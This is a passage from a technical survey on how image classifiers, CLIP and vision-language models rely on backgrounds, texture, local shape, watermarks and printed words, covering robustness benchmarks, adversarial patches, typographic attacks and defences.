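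Removing the background is a more direct test. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues used a segmentation program to separate the objects in a picture, replaced everything else with grey and classified what was left. Accuracy improved on every dataset they tried, including CounterAnimal, so backgrounds probably cause some of the errors there. But they also cropped and enlarged the object, which could help by itself, and one version of their method used the correct label to choose which object to classify. If a gap between the easy and hard groups remained without backgrounds, it would point to other differences, such as the animals' poses. *SwordBench* (2026) still uses the two groups as a test of unusual backgrounds.

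### Changing only the background

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. One CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the original photographs. The drop was close to zero for some classes and more than 50 points for others.

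This design removes differences in pose between the groups, but it brings back the problem of editing traces. The comparison is with unedited photographs, so the 23.8 points include any harm from editing, such as accidental changes to the object. In ImageNet-9, cutting and pasting alone harmed a ResNet-50's performance more than the wrong background did. A version of COVAR in which the editing model redraws each object's usual surroundings would separate the effect of editing from the effect of unusual surroundings.

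By the researchers' own measure, the background drove 15.6% of errors on these pictures, compared with 6.7% in CounterAnimal. They then made 11 altered copies of each picture, 396,000 images in total. Changing the object's size increased background reliance the most. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model, it lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the share of errors driven by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%. Altering the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but left that share nearly unchanged at 16.8%, so accuracy can fall sharply without greater reliance on the background.

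### Companion objects

Classifiers can also rely on other objects as context. Shetty and colleagues removed objects from COCO photographs and found that a classifier often scored "keyboard" higher when the keyboard was removed than when its companion objects were. In one photograph, the score was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 with the keyboard but without the monitors. Ordinary accuracy measures can hide this reliance. The classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88 out of 1, yet it failed this removal test in more than 90% of cases.

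The researchers also tested a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Removing a car noticeably changed the model's outline of the road in 21% of images and of the sidewalk in 22%. Most other removals had little effect on a given class, which suggests that the missing car, rather than flaws in the editing, caused the changes. In unedited photographs, the overlap between the predicted and true sidewalk was 0.67 when cars were present and 0.40 when they were not. Streets without cars may be harder to label for other reasons, but together the two results are good evidence that the model used cars to tell roads from sidewalks.

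Training on edited pictures with objects removed reduced the dependence on companion objects. With a loss that also penalised scores in the wrong order, failures for the computer mouse fell from 95% to below 36%, and average precision over all classes stayed at 0.60. For segmentation, similar training raised the sidewalk overlap in photographs without cars from 0.40 to 0.46. The gain was modest, but this training avoided the large drop in performance on ordinary pictures that followed training on random backgrounds, perhaps because removing one object leaves most of the photograph intact.

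### Marks on medical images

In medicine, the companion object may be something staff added, such as the ink marks around suspicious moles. Winkler and colleagues (2019) gave a skin-cancer classifier images of the same moles with and without ink marks. The marks raised its melanoma scores, so it wrongly flagged more harmless moles. Because the moles were the same, this is much stronger evidence that the ink caused the errors than a correlation between the two would be.

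Chest X-ray classifiers have a similar problem. Singla and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by DeGrave and colleagues that a network for detecting COVID-19 used text markers on the scans. Like the hospital's metal token in the pneumonia example, these markers carry information about where or how staff made the image, not about the patient's lungs.

### How people use context

People use context too. Biologists who can't identify an animal in a camera-trap picture often look at a clearer picture from the same burst and follow the animal between the two. Xiao and colleagues note that people may need the background when an object is blurred or distorted. They suggest that networks depend on backgrounds more than people do, since people can recognise most ImageNet objects without the background, but they did not test people on the recombined pictures.

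In *Scene Perception*, Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982) showed people scenes for a fraction of a second and asked whether a named object had appeared at a marked position. People were slower and less accurate if the object floated in the air, was the wrong size or was unlikely in that scene. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2020) and Bomatter and colleagues (2021) also found that context affects how accurately people recognise objects.

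People and machines are both less accurate on out-of-place objects, but they may differ more in how such an object affects their recognition of other objects. In the 1982 experiment, an out-of-place object did not make people worse at detecting the normal objects around it. In the elephant experiment, detectors stopped detecting or relabelled objects that the elephant did not touch. The tasks were very different, since the people only had to confirm or reject one name at one position. Nobody seems to have run both tasks on the same pictures.

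### When context is evidence

Singla and colleagues asked online workers whether the visual features behind a network's answers were part of the object (core) or not (spurious). The workers judged 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature, and labeled 630 as spurious. One feature, probably a mountain, was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "volcano". A model may still be right to use a spurious feature. A flame, for example, is not part of a matchstick but is good evidence of one, especially when its glare hides the stick.

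Probability theory gives a more useful standard. Let $o$ be the appearance of an animal and $b$ its background. If the background doesn't affect how the animal itself looks, then

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{camel}\mid o,b)}=\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid b)}{P(\text{camel}\mid b)}\times\frac{p(o\mid\text{cow})}{p(o\mid\text{camel})}$$

Suppose camels are 20 times as common as cows on sand, and cows are 20 times as common as camels on grass. If a distant, blurred animal on grass looks twice as much like a camel as a cow, the odds are still 10 to 1 that it is a cow, so a classifier should use the background. A clear view of a cow might favour "cow" by 10,000 to 1. Even on sand, the odds would then be 500 to 1 that the animal is a cow, and a classifier that answers "camel" has given the background far too much weight or the animal far too little.

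By this standard, some of the extra reliance on backgrounds for small objects in COVAR is reasonable, but errors on large, clear objects are not. The odds of finding each object against a given background must also stay the same where people use the model. Each camera trap has its own mix of species, so the scenery is legitimate evidence for classifying later pictures from the same camera, but relying on it at a new camera is a shortcut.

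Ink marks on skin can be a poor cue for a classifier even where they reliably predict melanoma. If a doctor marks a lesion and wants a second opinion, the doctor learns nothing from a score that rises because of the mark.

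## Texture, shape, image damage and viewpoint

Experiments with backgrounds and companion objects show how much a model relies on things other than the object. A model that used only the object could still recognise it by its outline, parts, colour or surface pattern. Researchers alter the object's own pixels to find out which of these matter.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. The result was a cat-shaped animal with grey, wrinkled skin. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71% confidence and the combined picture "Indian elephant" with 64%. Its next choices for the combined picture were a lemur and a black swan.

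An image like this, whose cues point to different classes, is called a cue conflict. The researchers made 1,280 of them by combining shapes and textures from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, car and clock. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly when shown separately. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then clicked on one of the 16 categories. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

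| | Answered by shape | Answered by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages count only answers that matched the image's shape or texture. Both people and networks gave many other answers, so ResNet-50 chose the texture's class in fewer than 77.9% of all trials.

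The participants' preference for shape was hard to change. A second group, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly as the first had. A third group, told to ignore shape and choose the texture, still often chose the shape.

Networks have little need to learn whole shapes to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNets, networks whose features each cover only a small patch of the image. A BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which can show fur but not a whole cat, had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

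### Training on painted photographs

If networks rely mainly on texture because it predicts the label, they should stop doing so when it no longer does. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is rendered in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the objects' shapes, but their textures carry almost no information about the class.

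After training on these pictures, a ResNet-50 answered by shape in 81% of cue conflicts, up from 22%. The network's design had not changed, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test sets, so the network could not simply have learned to ignore the traces of one method. However, it had trained on over a million pictures with misleading textures, so it was well prepared for a test that used the same kind of picture.

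The new preference lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from the standard network's 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both versions of ImageNet together gave 74.6%, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. A detector built on that last network had a mean average precision of 75.1 on a standard set of photographs, compared with 70.7 for one built on the standard network.

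### Objections to the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the test exaggerates the difference between people and networks. They find three flaws in the test.

The texture images also contain colour and pieces of shape, most obviously for manufactured objects. A bottle has no typical surface pattern, so Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many bottles side by side as the "bottle texture". A network that outputs "bottle" may have detected small bottle shapes.

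Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, while the shape occupies only part of the image. Because pooling adds up evidence from every position, the texture can determine the classification by covering more of the image, even if the network has no bias toward texture. A control experiment in the original study supports this objection. When Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with the texture of another class and left the background white, the networks' texture bias weakened. The researchers considered these images harder to interpret because the shapes and textures were less clearly distinct.

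The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on small icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have encouraged them to look for outlines. The groups given other instructions used the same icons, so their results don't rule this out.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy falls. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

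- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. They chose from a list of words instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

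| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP (Vision Transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Weakening the texture in images left the standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy, while shuffling pieces of the image to break up local shape left it with only 28%. A network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy from the shuffling, since each piece keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel.

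The ResNet-50 with modern training has the same design but was trained for longer and on more heavily altered images. It kept 62%, so the weakness is not built into the design. But some of those images contained blocks cut from other photographs, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such training may prepare a network for this test. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, did about as well.

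### Limits of the suppression test

The comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the alterations differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements at similar settings, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. Accuracy would probably fall further if the filter removed as much texture as the shuffle removes shape.

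Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges where the pieces meet. To measure the effect of these edges, the researchers copied them onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 7% with real shuffling, while ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%, respectively. The false edges therefore harm the older network a lot, though less than shuffling does.

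The scoring was stricter for networks than for people. A network's answer counted only if the correct category received more than half of the probability, whereas people only had to click on it. When the researchers accepted each network's top category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 75% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, almost the same as the 76% for people. The standard ResNet-50 improved only to 36%, so the stricter scoring does not fully explain its gap with people.

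Burgert and colleagues also chose most of the photographs by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them. These photographs probably contain several strong cues, so losing one matters less. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard network kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Texture matters more for these classes than for broader ones, presumably because breeds of dog differ less in shape than dogs and cars do. Even so, local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. The exceptions include zebras, spider's webs and stone walls.

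### Preference and dependence

The two papers have opposite titles, but their results are compatible. Suppose a network adds 3 to the logit of "cat" for a cat's shape and 4 for its fur, while no other class reaches more than 2. If the fur is removed, "cat" still has the highest logit, with 3 against at most 2. If elephant skin replaces the fur and adds 4 to "elephant", then "elephant" wins by 4 to 3. A network can therefore classify by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, without losing accuracy when texture is missing.

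The cue-conflict test measures which cue a network follows when two disagree, and the suppression test measures how well it performs without one of them. The cue-conflict test is more relevant to predicting what happens when an elephant appears in a living room, because the added object provides evidence for the wrong answer. The suppression test is more relevant to predicting how well a network classifies blurred photographs.

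In these experiments, the standard ResNet-50 rarely follows the outline when it conflicts with the texture, and it keeps 83% of its accuracy when the image is cut into nine pieces and shuffled. It seems to depend on parts larger than a patch of fur but smaller than the whole animal, and to make limited use of how those parts fit together.

Newer models rely more on shape. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, tested 83 CLIP models and 127 other classifiers on the original cue-conflict images. The CLIP models, including those with convolutional networks, chose shape more often than the other classifiers. Of two CLIP models trained on the same 80 million captioned images, the larger chose shape 54% of the time and the smaller 63%. Both figures are far below the human 95.9%, although the objections to the test apply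 here too.

Further training on ImageNet weakened the preference for shape. Tu and colleagues report shape shares between 31% and 51% for a group of models trained this way. When two models had the same design, the one trained on higher-resolution images was usually slightly more accurate on ImageNet and always chose shape less often. Sharper images show more surface detail, so the lower shape shares fit the idea that networks use whatever predicts the label.

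The cue a network relies on also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on satellite and aerial photographs relied more on texture. A field of crops has little shape to recognise, so relying on texture may be the right rule for that task.

### Damaged photographs

Noise, fog and compression can weaken several cues at once. The best-known test of such damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind $c$, the corruption error compares a model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

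$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_{s}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

Here $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate with damage $c$ at severity $s$. The average over all 15 kinds of damage is the mean corruption error, usually given as a percentage. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7% in Geirhos and colleagues' study, so it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that relying on shape helps networks classify damaged images, because noise and snow disturb textures more than outlines. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had an error score of 77.3%, no better than the standard network's. It did better with noise but worse with changes in brightness, JPEG compression and most kinds of blur. Training on both versions of ImageNet lowered the error score to 69.3%.

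The stylized-only network's error rate on undamaged photographs was already 16 points higher, so a similar error rate on damaged ones means that damage raised its error rate less. Someone choosing a network would still have no reason to prefer it. It is also unclear whether relying on shape produced the benefit of mixed training. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues which suggests that stylized images can make networks more robust independently of any preference for shape.

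### Damage and vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma). It altered pictures in 49 ways, most of them at three levels, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMBench and MMMU-Pro. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. MMBench is the more informative of the two, because many answers on MMMU-Pro did not depend on the picture.

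Nine of the models answered directly, and got between 85% and 91% of 869 MMBench questions right with undamaged pictures. At the mildest level, most kinds of damage cost each of them at most one point. A few alterations did far more harm. These are the average losses for the three Qwen models that answered directly, in percentage points:

| Alteration | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
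| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Across all nine models, mild glass blur reduced performance by 8.1 points, and the largest loss from strong enlargement was 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues describe current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that distortions disturb the small patches that Vision Transformers cut an image into, whereas noise and compression leave the picture's arrangement intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

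Some of the surprising results may come from how the researchers produced the damage. Glass blur usually swaps nearby pixels and also smooths the picture. The "mild" setting smooths less, so it may leave the most jagged edges. Stronger settings would then do less harm because they smooth those edges. For enlargement, the published settings give factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 but don't specify how the larger picture was fitted to the model's input. If the program cropped it to the original frame, only one thirty-sixth of the scene would remain at the strongest setting, and a loss of 30 points would be unsurprising.

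Turning a picture upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, because Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers even though mirroring can change the correct answer to a question about left and right, and inverting colours can change the correct answer about the colour of a car. The study has no results for people, so it can't show how much their scores would fall with the same changes.

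Saxena and colleagues also calculated mean corruption error, using Gemma instead of AlexNet as the baseline. The largest Qwen model scored 62.9%, the best result on MMBench. On undamaged pictures, its error rate was already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% versus 14.7%). The largest InternVL model scored 92.0%, and its error rate on undamaged pictures was 91% of Gemma's. In this study, the measure mostly reflects how accurate the models were on undamaged pictures.

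Two additional Qwen models reasoned step by step before answering, but strong enlargement still lowered their scores by 29.5 and 30.8 points. If a model loses a detail when it first processes the image, later reasoning can't recover it. All 11 models are fairly small, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

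Classifiers can also fail when a sharp, undamaged image shows a familiar object from an unfamiliar angle. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects in many positions and orientations. Networks that recognised the objects in their usual poses misclassified them in about 97% of poses. They labelled a school bus as a garbage truck, a punching bag or a snowplow, sometimes with very high confidence.

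The objects were computer models, but this can't be the main cause of the errors, because the networks recognised the same models in their usual poses. The 97% figure includes views that would be hard for people, and drivers rarely see a bus at a random angle. It therefore measures how small a share of possible views a network can handle, not how often it fails on the road.

Alcorn and colleagues also found that more than 99% of the poses that one ImageNet network misclassified misled two others. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it seems, because if each network fails on about 97% of all poses, an overlap of about 97% would occur even if their errors were unrelated.

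These failures count against the idea that networks recognise objects by texture alone. A bus on its side has the same yellow paint and windows as an upright one, so a rule based on surface patterns should still work. A rule based on local shape is more likely to fail, because turning an object changes the outline of every part and hides some parts. Photographs usually show buses upright and from the front or side, so a rule that fails from other angles rarely causes errors during training.

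CLIP models still have trouble with some kinds of unfamiliar images. Tu and colleagues used labels that identify what is unusual about each ImageNet validation photograph, such as its lighting, background or pose. CLIP models did better than other models of similar overall accuracy on six of ten such factors, but worse on pose and partly visible objects.

The test in VLM-RobustBench closest to a change of viewpoint is rotating the whole picture. Rotations of up to 30 degrees were not among the five most harmful alterations for any of the nine models on MMBench, though turning the picture upside down did considerable harm. Rotating a picture is an easier test than turning an object in space, because it doesn't reveal hidden parts of the object, such as the underside of a bus.

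### Shifts of a few pixels

Even a slight shift of a picture can change the label a classifier gives it. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted and resized photographs by amounts that people would barely notice. In some of their tests, a one-pixel shift changed a network's top prediction up to about 30% of the time.

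When a picture shifts, the features in a convolutional network should shift with it, leaving their average over all positions the same. In practice, a shift can change the classification. Azulay and Weiss trace this to the layers that reduce resolution by keeping only some positions. According to the sampling theorem, doing so preserves the signal only if it contains no detail too fine for the new spacing, and networks usually skip the smoothing that would remove such detail.

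A row of six feature values shows the effect:

| | Before the shift | After a shift of one position |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Every second value, starting with the first | 0, 1, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) |
| Smoothed first, then every second value | 0, ½, 0 (sum ½) | 0, ¼, ¼ (sum ½) |

Without smoothing, the feature vanishes when it moves to a position that the network skips. Smoothing replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, so the sum of the values the network keeps stays the same when the feature moves.

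Ignoring the edges of the picture, only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are certain to leave the average unchanged after five halvings of resolution. Of the 1,024 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts from 0 to 31 pixels, only the one with no shift at all has this guarantee. Vision Transformers have a related problem. If a model cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

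Azulay and Weiss argue that training on randomly shifted copies of photographs makes networks stable under shifts only for pictures similar to those in the training set. Photographers tend to put the subject near the centre and make it fairly large, so this training helps less when the object is small and in a corner.

Shifting an image by one pixel barely changes the object's shape, texture, colour or background. If the label changes, the cause can't be that the network relies on the wrong one of these cues. Its rule also depends on how the image lines up with the network's internal grid, an unintended dependence that using better cues would not correct.

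## Printed words and patterns that take over the decision

In the elephant experiment, the researchers picked the pasted objects at random, and an object that covered nothing else seldom changed the other detections much. An added object can change the model's output much more if someone chooses it for that purpose.

### Adversarial patches

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a convolutional network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, the network labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

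The sticker was an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make a classifier output a chosen class in any scene. The patch $\hat p$ is the pattern that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the target class, and $A(p,x,l,t)$ is scene $x$ with pattern $p$ added at position $l$ after a change $t$ in its size or rotation. The average runs over many scenes, positions and changes, so the result can't depend on one background. The logarithm favours patterns that work in every scene. A pattern that yields a 50% probability of "toaster" in every scene has an average log probability of −0.69, while one that yields 99% in half the scenes and 1% in the rest averages −2.3.

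Earlier adversarial examples were mostly invisible perturbations, which alter every pixel of one particular image by a tiny amount. A patch changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change them by any amount. The total change can be similar. An image 224 pixels on each side contains 150,528 color values, and if each can change by up to 8/255 of its range (a common limit in research), the changes add up to at most about 4,700 times the full range of one value. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels contains 7,500 values, each of which can change by its full range, so its limit is 7,500. The main practical difference is that an attacker needs control of the whole image to add an invisible perturbation, but only has to place a patch in view.

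Brown and colleagues inserted computed patches of various sizes at random positions in ImageNet photographs, using 400 photographs for each size, and did the same with an ordinary picture of a toaster. The computed patches were far more effective at producing the label "toaster", even though it was a correct second label only for photographs containing the toaster picture.

To work reliably on any scene, and on a network not used to compute it, a patch also had to be much larger than an alteration designed for a single image, which can be as small as one pixel in a 32-by-32 picture. The patch had some effect on a phone app that the researchers had not designed it for, but only when it filled a significant part of the view.

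### Known and unknown networks

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, give figures for one fixed size. They computed ten patches, each covering 5% of the picture, using three older networks. They then added each patch to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested both these networks and others. The table gives some of the results, in percent:

| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Labelled as the target class |
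|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to compute the patches) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 |
| ResNet-18 (used) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
| SqueezeNet (used) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |

On the 12 unfamiliar networks the researchers examined in detail, the patches produced the target class in only 0.3% to 10.6% of images, but accuracy still fell a lot. MobileNet's accuracy fell by 19.6 points, yet it gave the target label in only 1.7% of images, so most of its new errors were other wrong labels. Some of these errors probably occurred because the patch hid part of the object, as any square would. The patches often raised the target's score without making it the highest. For GoogLeNet, the target was among the top five classes in 32.6% of images.

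Three networks trained to resist invisible perturbations gave the target label for at most 0.5% of images, but the patches still lowered their accuracy by 13 to 16 points. These results are a lower limit on what an attacker could do, because patches computed for the network under attack would work better.

### Words that CLIP treats as objects

CLIP can make similar errors without any optimisation. HOLO's *OpenAI Computer Vision Model Fooled With Pen and Paper* (2021) quotes OpenAI's best-known example, in which CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod after researchers put a label with the word "iPod" on it.

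In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) measured how often a written word changes a classifier's decision. They wrote a word at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the pictures with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image features. Without the words, the classifier got 74.2% of the photographs right.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Labelled as the target class |
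|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best word the researchers found succeeded in 97% of images, but that rate is not typical, because they searched CLIP's features and the list of ImageNet classes for text that worked well.

Goh and colleagues attribute the errors to "multimodal neurons", features that respond both to an object and to its written name. One feature in CLIP responds to photographs of spiders, to the comic-book hero Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and, according to OpenAI, to the string "$$$". By contrast, in an older ImageNet network, a feature for detecting people responded to faces but not noticeably to drawings of faces or to text.

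The successful attacks with "meow" and "$$$" are good evidence for this explanation. Neither is the name of the target class, so the classifier can't simply be matching the written word to the class name. The researchers found both by looking for features that responded to particular text, then confirmed that adding the text changed the label. But adding a word changes many features at once, so these results don't show how much each feature contributes.

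*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, traces part of the process to certain attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image network. (An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.) These heads pass information about text in the image to the class token, so the text affects the image vector before CLIP compares it with any caption.

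Training probably rewards responding to printed words. A picture with "pizza" on a shop sign is more likely than most to have "pizza" in its caption, so a network that responds to the word will match more pictures to their captions. Like grass behind a cow, the word is useful evidence in the training data but becomes misleading when someone puts a label with that word on a dog.

Conflicting words also affect people. In the Stroop effect, people name a colour more slowly and make more errors when the word in front of them names a different colour. CLIP can't spend extra computation on a harder picture, and Goh and colleagues found that it had a very high error rate on this task.

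### Failures inside CLIP

*From What to How* starts from errors and looks for the features that cause them, whereas *Multimodal Neurons* started from the features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses CLIP's image information as a combination of a few components from a large set, many of which correspond to something recognisable. For each ImageNet class, the paper measures how much each component usually contributes to the class's score. It then examines images that CLIP matches strongly to the class even though they show something else, and flags any component that contributes far more than usual.

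After inspecting the flagged components by hand, they found more than 220 failure cases of four recurring kinds:

- words with two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- text in the image
- spurious visual features

The number shows that misleading text is one of several persistent problems, but it doesn't measure how often CLIP makes each error, because the researchers were looking for failures.

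They also compared CLIP's usual method of matching images to captions with linear classifiers trained on its image vectors. Caption matching handled spurious visual features better, but did much worse with text in the image and ambiguous words. One possible reason is that the caption "iPod" has to match anything associated with that word, including the written word itself, while a classifier trained on photographs of iPods can give more weight to their appearance. Larger CLIP models and longer captions did better. Beginning the caption with "an image of" was effective against misleading text, but less so against words with two meanings.

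### The carton watermark

Text can also become a cue by accident. Some of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, usually near the centre. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how a standard VGG16 network uses features of these watermarks to predict "carton". According to *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023), *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation photographs lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6%.

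Bykov and colleagues tested which other classes the watermarks affect. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 photographs and ran 20 ImageNet networks on the pictures with and without the strings. For each class, they calculated how reliably its score separated the marked pictures from the originals. Chinese watermarks raised the scores of "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", among others. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to them.

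Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits had weaker effects than Chinese characters, and they most affected classes whose images normally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". An association learned from the training photographs explains the effect of Chinese characters better than their stroke count does. Chinese characters often have more strokes, so their watermarks may have changed more pixels, which could explain a stronger effect but not why it was greater for brooms and cartons than for book jackets.

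The strings were random, so these networks were responding to how the script looked. But CLIP's errors depend on what a word means, at least in the Latin alphabet. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP could recognise Chinese, Arabic and Japanese script, but they found no example of it connecting words in those scripts to their meanings.

### What choosing the object adds

The averaging formula shows how a small patch can determine the label. Suppose a classifier divides a picture into 100 regions and gives "cup" a logit of 4. A real toaster covers 5 regions, each with evidence of 20 for "toaster", so averaging over the picture gives "toaster" a logit of only 1. A pattern covering the same 5 regions would raise the "toaster" logit above 4 if each region provided evidence of more than 80. The formula doesn't limit the evidence from a single region, and ordinary training doesn't correct the classifier's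 response to patterns that never appear in the training images.

As with the pasted elephant, the patch can change the classifier's answer without changing the original object's logit. In the banana photograph, a "toaster" logit about 4.6 above the "banana" logit would be enough to give "toaster" a probability of 99%. Brown and colleagues report only the probabilities, so the patch may also have lowered the "banana" logit.

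"Adversarial Patch" attributes the patch's effect to training with one label per picture, which teaches a network to pick the most salient item. A patch can be more salient than any real object. The paper predicts that a detector would label the patch "toaster" without changing its answers about the rest of the picture. The elephant experiment a year later makes that doubtful because pasting ordinary objects into pictures changed a detector's answers about other objects, though the experiment did not use adversarial patches.

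An elephant added at random will sometimes, by chance, have features that count for or against another class. Brown and colleagues searched for the pattern with the strongest effect, and Goh and colleagues searched for words that activated a useful feature. The classifier had learned from its training photographs to treat the carton watermark as evidence for a class, though nobody chose the watermark for its effect. The success rates of patches and words therefore show how poorly a classifier's score can reflect whether an object is present, but not how often an unplanned object will cause an error.

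### Defences and their costs

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a system to catch attacks by learning which surroundings normally go with each class and flagging detections that don't fit. If stickers make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to the detector, a nearby pedestrian crossing is a clue that the detector is wrong. In most tests, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacked and normal regions. However, such a system would probably also flag real objects in unusual surroundings, such as an elephant in a living room. *PatchCleanser* (2021) proposes a defence that has a robustness guarantee and works with any image classifier.

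Bykov and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on watermarks in networks that reuse features learned from ImageNet. They ranked one network's features by sensitivity to Chinese watermarks, removed the most sensitive ones and retrained only the final layer on a different set of photographs. Removing 0.5% of the features made the new classes much less dependent on watermarks, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on accuracy. Other shortcuts may remain, and Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that correcting one can increase reliance on others.

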